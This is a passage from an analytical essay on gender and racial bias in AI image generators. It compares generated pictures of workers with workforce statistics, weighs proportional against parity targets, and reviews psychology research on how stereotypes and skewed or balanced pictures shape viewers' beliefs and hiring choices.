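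OpenAI's results for race changed more. The share of individuals who looked white fell from 90% with DALL-E 3 to 67% with GPT-4o, and the share who looked Black rose from 0% to 19%. That is higher than the Black share of the US population, which is about 14%, although the prompts don't describe a national sample. The East Asian share fell from 7% to 2%.

*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) compared generators from more companies. Contreras works for Aymara, which makes the testing software. The 75 prompts each described a person at work, with 25 typically male occupations, 25 typically female ones and 25 that were neither. Each generator made one picture per prompt, and a language model judged whether the worker was a man. A human rater checked 140 of the pictures and agreed with the language model on 135. The table gives the share of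 men.

| Type of occupation | US workforce | All 13 generators | Runway Gen-4 | Amazon Nova Canvas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typically male | 81% | 93% | 96% | 64% |
| Neither | 50% | 68% | 40% | 44% |
| Typically female | 17% | 23% | 4% | 38% |

Contreras writes that the generators drew too few men in typically female jobs, but on average they drew too many, 22.5% compared with 17.0% in the workforce. As a group, the generators exaggerated the gender imbalance in typically male jobs and slightly understated it in typically female ones.

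Gen-4's results show why auditors shouldn't rely on totals. Men made up 47% of all the workers it drew, a nearly even split, but it showed almost nobody in a job atypical for their gender.

Nova Canvas over-represented women in typically male jobs, where they made up 36% of the workers it depicted, compared with 19% of US workers in those jobs. It similarly over-represented men in typically female jobs. Contreras ranks it as the fairest of the 13 generators because the fairness score measures distance from an even split. Measured against real shares, it was the furthest off in these two kinds of job. Each of its figures is based on about 25 pictures, with a margin of error of nearly 20 points, so the exact ranking means little.

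Gupta and Brown tested whether newer versions of Stable Diffusion are more accurate. They generated 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations, using five prompt wordings and four versions, and labelled them with the program DeepFace. On average, the share of women was 27 percentage points below the US workforce figure in version 1.5, 28 in version 2.1, 31 in SDXL and 20 in version 3 Medium. Men were a majority (57.6%) in the pictures of ten occupations that Gupta and Brown class as historically female.

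DeepFace may partly explain that last result. It labelled 35% to 42% of the nurses as men, while Naik and Nushi's human labellers identified almost all the nurses from an early Stable Diffusion version as women. Gupta and Brown had one person check 50 pictures, which is too few to rule out a problem with particular occupations. They also ran DeepFace with a setting that makes it assign a gender even when it finds no face. If DeepFace's errors are similar for all four versions, the comparison between versions is more reliable than the individual percentages.

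They also made 20 pictures for each of five occupations with OpenAI's GPT-image-1. Six of the 20 firefighters (30%) were women, compared with 8% of firefighters in the US. A generator that drew women at the real rate would produce six or more women in 20 pictures well under 1% of the time. But all 20 construction workers were men, so the same generator can overstate women's share in one male-dominated job and show no women in another.

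Small audits of the same system can produce very different results. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, asked DALL-E 3 for ten CEOs and ten nurses without mentioning diversity. Seven of the CEOs and three of the nurses were women. In *The Digital Mirror* (2025), by contrast, women were only 47% of the people DALL-E 3 drew in jobs where they hold over 90% of positions in Finland, and 3% in jobs that are gender-balanced there. OpenAI's figure of 86% men also makes the result from ten CEOs look unusual.

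The Finnish comparison included a more accurate generator, Ideogram. Women's share of its pictures was 98% for the most female group of occupations and 65%, 48%, 35% and 8% for the next four. Each figure fell within the band that defined its group. Ideogram may still have been wrong about individual occupations, but its results suggest that exaggeration isn't inevitable, though it remains common. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) compared five other generators with German employment figures and found systematic biases.

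### A lean towards men and a stretched gap

A generator can miss the real shares by favouring one gender everywhere, or by making men's jobs more male and women's jobs more female. van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, separate the two with a regression. In simplified form, if p is the real share of men in an occupation and q is the share in the output,

ln(q / (1 − q)) = α + β ln(p / (1 − p))

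A generator that copied reality would have α = 0 and β = 1. A positive α means that the generator leans towards men in every occupation, and a β above 1 means that it exaggerates the differences between occupations. When α = 0, the formula is the same as the one for distribution sharpening, with β as the power k.

Contreras's three averages fit the equation to within half a point if α is about 0.76 and β about 1.26. With the lean alone, an occupation that is half men would be shown as 68% men. Stretching alone would give 86% men in typically male jobs and 12% in typically female ones. Adding the lean raises those figures to 93% and 23%, which increases the exaggeration in men's jobs and more than cancels it in women's jobs. Three averages can support only a rough fit, but the fit explains why generators may exaggerate how male engineering is without exaggerating how female nursing is.

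Image search engines underrepresented women before image generators existed, but to a lesser degree than the generators do. Naik and Nushi cite an earlier study in which an occupation with 50% women would have about 45% women in its search results.

van der Linden and colleagues applied their method to text. They had four language models write more than 1.5 million short profiles of US workers in 41 occupations. On average, White workers were 31 points below their real share and Black workers 9 points below, while Hispanic workers were 17 points above theirs and Asian workers 12 points above. Nearly all the housekeepers were Hispanic. A majority group can thus fall far below its base rate while old stereotypes survive. This matters for pictures too if a language model chooses the people before the generator draws them, as GPT-4o does in Nizam and Davis's system.

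### Whether generators add to their training data

An image generator may exaggerate real differences because its training pictures already do, or because of how it uses those pictures, for example by increasing their imbalances. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) tested this with Stable Diffusion because its training data, a collection called LAION, was public.

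They searched LAION's captions for 62 occupations and sampled 500 pictures for each. They then generated 500 pictures for each occupation with each of four prompts, such as "a photo of the face of an engineer", and used software to label gender. If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures, their measure is

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Women were about 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and about 10% of those in the generated ones, so A = 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points, which looks like strong amplification.

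But people write captions differently from prompts. A caption is more likely to mention a person's gender when that gender is unexpected. Captions mentioned the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Suppose that 25 of 100 mechanics in the training pictures are women. About 8 women and 52 men would then have captions that don't mention gender, so women would be only 13% of that group. A generator that shows 13% women for "a mechanic" has therefore reproduced its most relevant training examples quite faithfully.

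Engineers follow this pattern. Women were about 40% of the engineers whose captions mentioned gender and about 10% of those whose captions didn't. They were also about 10% of the engineers the generator produced. Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison for all the occupations, making the captions and prompts more similar each time.

| Training captions in the comparison | Average amplification |
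|---|---|
| All that name the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Those without gender words | 8.66 |
| Those most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Those most similar to the prompt, without gender words | 4.35 |
| Original captions, also used as the prompts | 0.68 |

Matching the captions more closely to the prompts removes about two thirds of the apparent amplification. When the researchers used the captions as prompts, nearly all of it disappeared. This is partly to be expected, because many captions state the gender and the generator follows them. But average amplification was still small, at 2.05 points, when they used only captions that don't state the gender.

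Some amplification may remain. With both restrictions in place, two of the four prompts still gave a statistically significant result, and "a portrait photo of" gave 8.72 points. *Fair Diffusion* (2023) selected training pictures by how well they matched the prompt. On average, Stable Diffusion's pictures were more skewed than these training pictures, but not consistently across occupations, and its pictures of designers were less skewed.

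Whatever the explanation, someone who asks for "an engineer" still gets about 10% women, but the explanation does affect the remedy. Adding pictures of women engineers may do little for users who type only "engineer" if every new picture is captioned "female engineer". Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble real prompts, which here would mean leaving out some of the gender words.

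The wording of the prompt also matters. In the same experiments, "a portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men and "a photo of an attorney at work" mostly women, so an auditor who tried only one prompt could reach either conclusion, depending on which one.

### Women who look younger than men

A generator can show the right number of women and still misrepresent them. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Nature, 2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan tested the stereotype that associates women with youth. They chose it because age, unlike intelligence or kindness, has an objective value against which a stereotype can be checked.

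One study analysed nearly 1.4 million non-generated images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube, which resemble the material that image generators learn from. Women looked younger than men in every collection. For celebrities, the study used real ages and dated photographs, so mistaken guesses about age can't explain the gap. The female celebrities were on average 6.5 years younger than the male ones on IMDb, 5.4 in Google Images and 3.3 on Wikipedia. Nine language models also associated women with younger ages than men. In GPT-2 Large, the more a social category was associated with men, the more it was associated with older age, with a correlation of .87.

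US census data since 2009 show no clear difference between the ages of working women and men. The census figures don't give age by gender for each occupation, so the researchers matched 867 occupations from Google Images to census categories and compared whole industries. In sales, women were older than men in every census year they examined, but men were older in the pictures, so the images reversed the real difference rather than exaggerating it. Industry averages may still hide real gaps in some occupations, probably including medicine, where women are a larger share of recent graduates than of older doctors.

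The age gap in the pictures was slightly larger for occupations with higher status or pay. The correlations were about .1, so status and pay each explain about 1% of the variation in the gap.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 459 people from a representative US sample. Each participant considered 22 of 54 occupations. One group searched Google Images for each occupation, uploaded a picture and estimated the average age of people in that job. The control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, before making the same estimates.

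For the same occupation, people who had uploaded a picture of a woman gave an average age 5.5 years lower than people who had uploaded a picture of a man. This difference probably overstates the effect of the pictures, because participants chose which ones to upload, and someone who already thought of a job as young and female may have picked a young woman. The control group provides a better comparison. Its members also gave ages about 2.2 years lower for occupations they believed women mostly held, and this gap was 0.8 years wider among participants who had searched for pictures of the jobs. The pictures therefore seem to have modestly strengthened an existing belief.

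Guilbeault and colleagues also had ChatGPT generate roughly 35,000 résumés for applicants with male or female names. It made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average, with 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience. When it scored résumés, it favoured older applicants, especially older men, but rated young women above young men.

At least one image generator shows the same pattern. For the *Imagen 3* report, Google's developers generated 100 pictures for each of 140 professions. Software judged 36% of the people to look feminine, up from 30% with Imagen 2. It judged 86% of the people who looked feminine to be under 35, compared with 60% of those who looked masculine. A developer could raise the share of women to any target and still leave most of them looking like junior staff. Preventing that would require targets for the ages of women and men as well as their numbers.

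### Where the targets agree

When a generator exaggerates a gap, proportional and parity targets both require a change in the same direction. Suppose 7% of the US doctors it shows are women, while the real share is 39%. Both targets require raising the figure by at least 32 points, which is about three quarters of the correction needed to reach parity at 50%. Only the parity target requires the last 11 points.

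The same calculation works for any occupation. If g is the percentage of women in the pictures and r the percentage in the workforce,

agreed = max(0, min(r, 50) − g, g − max(r, 50))

disputed = |50 − r|

The size of the dispute depends only on the occupation, but the agreed correction also depends on how the generator performs. In the table, the picture share for doctors is invented and the rest are measured.

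| Occupation and generator | Women in pictures | Women in US workforce | Agreed correction | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor (invented) | 7% | 39% | 32 points up | 11 points |
| Judge, Stable Diffusion | 3% | 34% | 31 up | 16 |
| Teacher, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 17% | 74% | 33 up | 24 |
| Nurse, early Stable Diffusion | about 100% | 87% | 13 down | 37 |
| Construction worker, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0% | 4% | 4 up | 46 |
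| Firefighter, GPT-image-1 | 30% | 8% | none | 42 |

Both targets would raise the share of men among generated nurses, but a proportional target would stop at 13%, while parity would continue to 50%. For construction workers, the correction common to both targets is tiny, and it would be similarly small for welding and other trades with very few women. For firefighters, a proportional target would remove most of the women whom GPT-image-1 shows, while parity would add more.

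Doctors are thus a fairly easy case. Across the 20 occupations in Gupta and Brown's audit, the disputed part averages 31 points. They deliberately included many jobs with lopsided demographics, so the average for all occupations may be lower.

Even in medicine, the two targets can agree on only a small part of the correction for race. If a generator shows no Black doctors, their share should rise to about 6% under either target, but equal shares among four racial groups would require another 19 percentage points.

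As image generators become more accurate, supporters of proportional shares and supporters of equal shares will agree on fewer changes. If a generator shows women as 3% of judges, its makers can improve it a great deal before they have to choose between the two targets. Once a generator matches the workforce, any further change in these shares moves it away from the proportional target.

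## How beliefs about what groups do become rules about what they should do

Someone who sees pictures of US orthopaedic surgeons that accurately show 93 men in every 100 might conclude that men are better suited to surgery, or that women ought to leave it to them, although the workforce figures support neither conclusion.

### What people expect of women and men

Descriptive and prescriptive stereotypes overlap a great deal, as Heilman explains in *Description and Prescription* (2001), a review of research on women at work. Many people think women typically are kind, helpful and sympathetic, and also that they should be. Psychologists call these traits "communal", and use "agentic" for traits people associate with men, such as forcefulness, independence and decisiveness. Some rules, called proscriptions, concern what people should not be. For example, people often disapprove of women for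 the same forcefulness they value in men.

For *What women and men should be, shouldn't be, are allowed to be* (2002), Deborah Prentice and Erica Carranza had students rate how typical various traits were of women and men, and how desirable American society considered each trait in women and in men. They then compared a trait's desirability for one gender with its desirability for people in general, and identified four kinds of rule. The table shows examples for women.

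| | Stricter for women | Looser for women |
|---|---|---|
| Desirable trait | Should be warm and kind | Needn't be as decisive |
| Undesirable trait | Shouldn't be arrogant | May be shy |

Ratings of what is typical of a group can differ from ratings of what society wants from it. Prentice and Carranza found that people saw women as closer than men to what society wanted, so the rules don't simply restate what people think is typical.

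Rules also differ between countries. Bosson, Wilkerson and colleagues (2022), in *Harder Won and Easier Lost*, asked 27,343 undergraduates in 62 countries how desirable agency, communion, weakness and dominance were in men and women, and found that their measures were comparable across countries. Sczesny, Nater and colleagues (2025), in *How women and men should (not) be*, compared seven nations and found that people in the United States, Turkey, India and Ghana thought women shouldn't be dominant or demanding, while people in Switzerland and Sweden ruled out no trait for women. But men face more pressure to keep a high status where gender equality is high, according to the University of Bern's *Men face more social status pressure when gender equality is high*.

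People think women are already kind, yet they insist strongly that women should be. *Behind Closed Doors* (Martin and Flynn, 2026) raises this puzzle and argues that people also suspect women of being less kind in private than in public. If so, some of the pressure on women to be kind may come from doubt that they really are, and not from a belief that kindness is typical of them.

### Two ways to lose a promotion

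In a 1999 paper on sex discrimination, Diana Burgess and Eugene Borgida argued that employers can discriminate through beliefs about what a group does or beliefs about what it should do. Heilman describes how each kind of belief leads to discrimination.

Descriptive beliefs lead to what Heilman calls a lack of fit. An evaluator compares the traits a job seems to need with the traits a candidate seems to have. Most people think senior managers need toughness and competitive drive. If the evaluator thinks women lack both, a woman will look like a poor choice even when her qualifications are identical to a man's. That expectation also affects how the evaluator interprets her later behaviour. Frequent phone calls may look like slacking when a woman makes them but like productive work when a man does. When the woman's team does well, the evaluator can credit her colleagues instead of her.

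Undeniable success removes a woman's apparent lack of fit, but people can still penalize her because of prescriptive beliefs. She has shown traits that the job needs but that many people think a woman shouldn't have. Heilman cites a 1998 study by the psychologist Laurie Rudman in which people responded worse to women who promoted themselves than to women who didn't. Rudman and other researchers call such penalties backlash. Christa Nater, a psychologist at the University of Bern, told CTV News in *Gender stereotypes persist based on what we see in society* that men can also face discrimination. For example, a caring man who applies for a childcare job may meet obstacles because he doesn't fit the stereotype.

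The accounting firm Price Waterhouse put off making Ann Hopkins a partner, although she had helped to win a large government contract. One partner advised her to walk, talk and dress more femininely. When the US Supreme Court ruled on her case in 1989, the lead opinion objected to employers "assuming or insisting" that employees match their group's stereotype. This covers both relying on a stereotype as a description and enforcing it as a prescription.

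Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein found that people rely much more on clearly relevant facts about a person than on a stereotype of the group. This is reassuring when someone wrongly guesses that a woman isn't decisive, because such facts can correct the guess. But they can't help her with someone who objects to decisive women, and may make matters worse.

### Traits inferred from jobs

Alice Eagly's social role theory explains where many descriptive stereotypes come from. People see women looking after children more often than they see men doing it, and infer that women are warm and nurturing. They tend to overlook how much the role requires that behaviour of anyone who fills it.

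In *Evidence for the Social Role Theory of Stereotype Content* (2014), Koenig and Eagly tested the theory on many groups besides women and men. They asked people which occupations were especially common in groups such as Hispanics, the rich and high school dropouts, and the answers were generally accurate. For White women, members of the public named teachers, office workers and nurses most often.

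Participants then rated the groups and the jobs on communion and on a combined scale of agency and competence. If the theory is right, people's view of White women should resemble their view of teachers, office workers and nurses. Across three samples with 22 to 26 groups each, the correlation between a group's rating and the average rating of its typical jobs was .71 to .73 for communion and .87 to .90 for agency and competence. When the researchers paired groups with jobs at random, the correlations were close to zero.

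The influence could run the other way, because people might think nurses are warm only because most nurses are women. Koenig and Eagly therefore had people rate six broad types of work from short descriptions that named no occupation. They then used a database of what each job involves to combine these ratings into a score for that job. The new scores still correlated with the group stereotypes, at .53 for communion and .83 for agency and competence. The lower figure for communion may mean that gender had influenced the earlier job ratings. Koenig and Eagly suggest another reason, that formal descriptions of work list tasks and leave out the relationships that call for warmth.

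They also ran an experiment with 623 people in the US. Each participant read that demographers expected a group to become unusually common in certain jobs within 25 to 30 years. One version said that White men would often be teachers, homemakers and nurses. Participants then predicted how society would view the group in 2040. The future jobs affected these predictions more than the group's identity did. Partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside, was .16 for communion, .17 for agency and .21 for competence when the factor was the jobs. It was .03 or .04 when the factor was the group.

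This is good evidence that people expect stereotypes about a group to change when its jobs change, but weaker evidence that the stereotypes do change. The participants predicted other people's views after reading an explicit statement that the workforce would change. People who see a picture of a male nurse get no such statement and can treat him as an exception. Koenig and Eagly list this habit as one reason stereotypes change slowly when a few people enter a new role.

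### What happened as women's work changed

Rudman and colleagues objected in 2012 that women's roles had changed substantially without a matching change in gender stereotypes. Eagly and four colleagues later examined 16 US polls from 1946 to 2018, covering about 30,000 adults, and found that some stereotypes had changed a lot. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Eagly reports that by 2018, 86% of Americans said women and men were equally intelligent, and most of the rest said women were more intelligent. But the belief that women are more compassionate and affectionate had grown stronger, and the belief that men are more ambitious and aggressive had hardly changed.

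In Eagly's explanation, a new job changes a group's stereotype only if the job seems to require different traits. Women earned more degrees, which made them look more competent. Many then went into teaching, nursing and social work, which made them look more communal. Men kept most of the jobs that people associate with assertiveness.

In January 2026, Nater, Miller, Eagly and Sczesny published a comparison of gender stereotypes across countries in *PNAS*. They used a 1995 Gallup poll of 22 nations and their own 2023 survey of 40, with more than 25,000 respondents in all. Respondents judged whether traits such as ambition, affection and intelligence were more typical of women or of men. According to the University of Bern's *Gender stereotypes reflect what women and men do in their society*, most people in every nation considered men more agentic and women more communal, while in most nations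 they considered the two equally competent.

More people saw women as the communal gender in nations where women were more concentrated in care and service jobs, and more people saw the genders as equally competent in nations where women earned more degrees. The universities' announcements give the direction of these links but not their size. The links can't establish that jobs cause the beliefs, because nations also differ in wealth, religion and much else, and beliefs could influence which jobs women take.

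In nations where women had more political power, people saw women as more communal but not as more agentic, which seems to count against the theory. A possible explanation from Northwestern University is that women in government tend to run departments for families and children rather than finance or defence. That may well be true, but if the theory can explain either result, this finding doesn't test it very well.

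In *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language*, Napp (2023) analysed texts from more than 70 countries and found that words for men were more closely associated with careers and science, and words for women with family and the arts, in more economically developed and individualistic countries. This finding challenges the expectation that prosperity or equal rights will dissolve stereotypes, but it needn't contradict social role theory. Meeussen, Van Laar and colleagues (2026) note in *The Gender Gap in the Care Economy* that economically developed countries support more equal rights for women and men, yet have labour markets that are highly segregated by gender.

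### From common to right

Social role theory explains why someone might think women are warm. Disapproving of a woman who isn't is a further step. Steven Roberts, Susan Gelman and Arnold Ho studied that step in *So It Is, So It Shall Be*, using two invented groups called Hibbles and Glerks. Children aged 4 to 13 and adults learned that the groups differed in harmless ways, such as which berries they ate. They then judged a Hibble who ate the berries more typical of Glerks.

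The children disapproved, although nobody had told them of any rule, and younger children disapproved more than older ones. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* reports that some explained their answers with phrases such as "that's not allowed". The researchers later found the same tendency in China, with some differences, in *Children's descriptive-to-prescriptive tendency replicates (and varies) cross-culturally*. Children judge animals this way too. In *Categories convey prescriptive information across domains and development*, children aged 4 to 9 said it was wrong for an animal to behave in a way unusual for its kind.

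Adults do something similar with moral questions. In the nine experiments of *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, Lindström, Jangard and colleagues (2018) varied how common selfish and generous behaviour was. People judged either kind as more moral, and less deserving of punishment, when it was common. Lindström told the Karolinska Institutet (2017) that the effect could help explain why moral attitudes change over time. Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas found that people also infer what is common from what is right, and confuse the two when recalling what they have read.

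Surveys show the same association outside the laboratory. In *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people*, more than 35,000 people in 31 countries rated eight questionable acts, such as cheating on taxes, for the European Values Study. People who thought an act was common also tended to find it easier to justify. These answers are weaker evidence than the experiments, because people who cheat on their taxes have a motive to believe that cheating is common.

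Based on five studies with 629 children and adults, Tworek and Cimpian offer an explanation for why people move from "is" to "ought". People usually explain a pattern by something inherent in the things involved, and overlook history and circumstance. Asked why people give roses on Valentine's Day, they think of the beauty of roses, which easily leads them to think that roses are the right gift. Someone who sees 93 male surgeons could likewise attribute the pattern to men's steady nerves, without considering who got the training places. If this explanation is correct, a note on why the profession is so male might make viewers less likely to turn the fact into a rule, while a note that gave only the percentage would leave them to supply their own reason.

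Other results suggest limits to people's tendency to treat what is common as right. In *Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences* (2022), Endress and Ahmed found that people considered an act more acceptable when a larger number of different people did it, but in their main experiment the effect was statistically significant only for morally neutral acts. These limits offer little reassurance about skewed pictures, because choosing a career is presumably morally neutral and an image generator usually draws a different person each time.

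In *Sensitivity to Ingroup and Outgroup Norms*, Goldring and Heiphetz asked participants what a character would consider moral. Participants expected the character to be influenced by what was common in the character's own group, but not by what was common in another group. A girl who sees many male surgeons may therefore draw no rule for herself from what the men do, though she might still draw one from the absence of women.

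A bigger difference between these experiments and pictures of doctors is how unusual the exceptions are. Eating the wrong berries breaks a simple pattern that separates two groups, but women doctors are common in the US. The experiments with Hibbles and Glerks don't establish how rare something must be before people disapprove of it. Their results apply more naturally to orthopaedic surgery, where women are rare, than to medicine as a whole.

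### Accurate pictures that support a rule

A rule such as "surgeons should be men" has no base rate for a developer to match. If a poll found that 20% of adults agreed with it, that figure would measure how common the opinion is, and the developer couldn't use it to decide how many surgeons to draw as women.

Accurate pictures can still suggest such a rule by linking a job to one gender. Koenig and Eagly measure how typical a job is of a group by dividing the group's share of the job by its share of all employed people. Women are about 47% of employed people in the US, but 7% of orthopaedic surgeons (a ratio of 0.15) and 87% of nurses (1.85). A generator with a proportional target would preserve that contrast. Under parity, women would be half of the people pictured in every job, so the ratio would always be 1 and the pictures would give viewers no reason to connect either gender with particular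 work. For doctors in general, the real ratio is 0.83, so parity would remove a much weaker cue.

The same theory also gives a reason to expect that parity in generated images will do little to change stereotypes. If stereotypes come from the jobs people see women and men doing, pictures will have trouble changing them while people see something different in schools, hospitals and building sites. Nater argues that campaigns against gender stereotypes are likely to succeed only if women and men come to hold more equal positions in society. The researchers' proposals include parental leave for fathers and better childcare, which would change who does which work.

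A simple model shows when pictures might matter. Suppose a fraction w of the examples of a job that someone sees are generated pictures with equal shares, and the rest reflect the real share r. The percentage of women that person sees is then

s = 50w + r(1 − w)

Most people have met many schoolteachers, so pictures that show equal numbers of women and men make almost no difference to the share of women they see. If 74% of real teachers are women and these pictures are 5% of the examples people see, about 73% of all the examples will be women. Few people meet orthopaedic surgeons, so the same kind of pictures has a larger effect. If the pictures are 80% of the examples, the share of women people see rises from 7% to about 41%.

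The model assumes that a picture counts as much as a real person, which is doubtful, especially if viewers know that the surgeon doesn't exist. But social role theory doesn't exclude pictures. Koenig and Eagly say that people observe roles "directly or indirectly through media", and Eagly mentions news reports, films and the internet. Pictures are more likely to change what people believe about surgeons than what they believe about women, because people also base their beliefs about women on the mothers, teachers, colleagues and others they know.

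## What viewers learn from skewed and from balanced pictures

Researchers have tested what people learn from pictures of workers by varying the mix of faces shown. Depending on the experiment, participants then estimate a group's share of the workers in a job, complete a measure of attitudes or automatic associations, or make a choice, such as which applicant to hire. The results differ by type of measure, and nearly all come from tests given within minutes of seeing the pictures.

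### Estimates of who does a job

In 2015, Kay, Matuszek and Munson, in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, asked people in the US what percentage of workers in various occupations were women. Two weeks later, the participants saw eight search results for the same occupation and answered again. The researchers had changed the mix of men and women in the results, and they hid their purpose among questions about education, prestige and job growth. On average, the second answers fitted this equation:

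later estimate = 0.07 + 0.80 × earlier estimate + 0.07 × share of women in the pictures

Someone who first said 20% would say about 23% after seeing eight men and about 30% after seeing eight women. The 7-point difference is statistically significant, but its confidence interval runs from about 2 to 12 points.

The gap between a proportional and a parity target is usually smaller than the gap between no women and all women, so its effect on estimates should be smaller too. For US orthopaedic surgeons, the two targets differ by 43 points, and the equation predicts that people who saw the parity set would give estimates about 3 points higher than people who saw the proportional set. For doctors in general, the estimates would differ by less than 1 point.

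Seeing many pictures might shift a person's estimate more than seeing eight. In the equation, the earlier estimate counts for about eleven times as much as the eight pictures, or as much as about 90 pictures. If every new picture carried the same weight, seeing 90 would move a person's estimate roughly halfway to the share shown. Kay and colleagues expect repeated exposure to have an effect of this kind, citing cultivation theory, the idea from television research that people's beliefs drift towards the world they see on screen. But they showed each participant only one set of pictures per occupation.

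In an experiment reported in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024), each participant looked at six generated faces of people in one job, answered questions about each face, and then estimated the percentage of White people or of men in that job in the US. One set of faces came from Stable Diffusion XL and showed only White people or only men. The other came from a version that the researchers had tuned towards equal shares, and showed either one person from each of six racial groups or three men and three women. Another 135 people made each estimate without seeing any faces.

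Participants who saw the equal sets gave lower estimates than those people did. The all-male set raised the estimated share of men, but the all-White set made no significant difference. Two further experiments, on how many Middle Eastern men have beards and how many Middle Eastern women cover their heads, found that pictures could both raise and lower estimates.

AlDahoul and colleagues describe viewers' lower estimates of the White share as reduced bias, but these estimates may be less accurate. Only 17% of the faces in the racially equal set were White, while White people are a large majority of US workers. If 70% of dietitians were White, a viewer whose estimate fell from 65% to 55% would count as less biased by this measure even though the estimate had become less accurate.

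The researchers told some participants that the pictures were AI-generated and others that an artist had made them, but the label made no significant difference. Participants' estimates moved even though neither label gave them a reason to treat six faces as a sample of the workforce. This is some evidence against the suggestion that viewers will discount balanced pictures once they know where they come from, although nobody told these viewers that the mix was deliberate. Participants had also just classified every face by race or gender, so some may have guessed the experiment's purpose and taken the faces as a hint.

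Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, used a less direct question. Participants saw photographs of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and chose the one most likely to be a financial manager. They then viewed Stable Diffusion pictures of financial managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task. White men were 85% of the managers in these pictures, while men of all races hold only 44.3% of these jobs in the US. Participants chose the White man 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the figure fell by about 1 percentage point. Glickman and Sharot say that further research must establish whether the effect lasts.

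### Associations and attitudes

In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) asked 423 people which gender they associate with different occupations. Some first used Google Images to find and upload pictures of 22 occupations, and others used Google News to find written descriptions of them. A control group searched for unrelated things, as in the same team's later experiment on age. All three groups then rated the occupations on a slider from female to male.

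People who had searched for pictures gave more strongly gendered ratings than the text and control groups, according to Scimex's *Online images aren't keeping up when it comes to addressing gender bias*. They also showed more bias on an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words into paired categories. Stanford University's *Online images speak louder than words when it comes to gender stereotypes* (2024) reports that they still showed some of this bias three days later.

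Smith and colleagues cite both the 2024 experiment and Kay's as evidence that pictures can alter beliefs about real group shares, but only Kay and colleagues asked participants to estimate a share. A person can associate carpentry almost entirely with men and still know roughly how many carpenters are women. The 2024 experiment also compared pictures with text, so although it gives a reason to worry about skewed pictures, it doesn't show how balanced ones would affect the same people.

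Sim, Brigham and colleagues made that comparison in 2025 in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*. They told participants that the study was an evaluation of a new image generator. Participants picked prompts for 12 occupations from a list, six associated with men and six with women, and saw four pictures for each. The researchers had already generated the pictures and controlled how many showed women. A comparison group saw only objects, such as books and phones. Afterwards, everyone took an implicit association test of whether they linked brilliance more with men and friendliness more with women. A score of zero means no such link, and higher scores mean a stronger one.

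| Pictures shown | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects only | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| All four fit the stereotype | 0.18 | – | – |
| At least three of four fit the stereotype | 0.15 | – | – |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| All four against the stereotype | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| No pictures at all | – | 0.18 | – |

Stereotypical pictures didn't strengthen the link, perhaps because participants already held it. Pictures that reversed the stereotype clearly weakened it in the first study. In the second, the reduction was significant only in comparison with people who had seen no pictures, and in the third it disappeared. Sim and colleagues suggest that news about diversity programmes may have made people tired of the subject by February 2025, when they ran the third study. Chance is a simpler explanation. Pooling the three comparisons with the objects-only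 groups gives a reduction of about 0.11 standard deviations, just short of statistical significance.

The equal sets match a parity target more closely, and they had no detectable effect. In both studies that included them, scores were slightly higher after the equal sets than after pictures of objects. Together, these results make it unlikely that a single session of viewing equal sets lowers scores by more than about a tenth of a standard deviation. No mix of pictures in the first study changed how much participants openly agreed that men are more often brilliant.

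In the third study, Sim and colleagues also asked participants what generators should show. Accurate shares were the most popular choice, at 44%, followed by equal shares at 32%. A further 18% said it didn't matter, 4% wanted pictures that reverse the usual pattern, and about 1% wanted exaggerated gaps. Women who had seen only objects mostly preferred accurate shares, while women who had seen equal or reversed sets leaned towards equal ones. Men preferred accurate shares whatever they had seen. Seeing equal pictures may therefore make some viewers like them more, even if it doesn't change their other attitudes.

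Viewers' sense of whether they would fit into a field is a different kind of attitude, closer to career interest. *An Image of Society* (2021), by Danaë Metaxa and colleagues, found that image searches still underrepresented women, showing 42% women for a field that was half women. In a second study, the researchers varied the share of women and people of colour in search results and asked participants about their impressions of the occupation and whether they would belong in it. Both the mix and the viewer's own race and gender affected the answers. An average over all viewers could therefore hide an effect on the people a parity target is meant to encourage.

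### Hiring and other choices

The largest effects come from *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (Vlasceanu and Amodio, 2022), which used four jobs that few Americans know: chandler, draper, peruker (wigmaker) and lapidary. In one experiment, 130 participants saw image results in which either 90% or 50% of the workers were men, the proportions that Google showed for "person" in countries with high and low gender inequality.

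Before seeing the pictures, participants tended to think that a man was more likely to do each job. After the equal sets, they picked a woman as the more likely worker 58% of the time, compared with 31% after the mostly male sets. When they then chose between a male and a female applicant, the equal sets raised the chance of choosing the woman by about 25 percentage points. The change in who seemed typical statistically accounted for about two thirds of this effect. In two later experiments, with 137 and 128 participants, pictures with a majority of women shifted judgements towards women.

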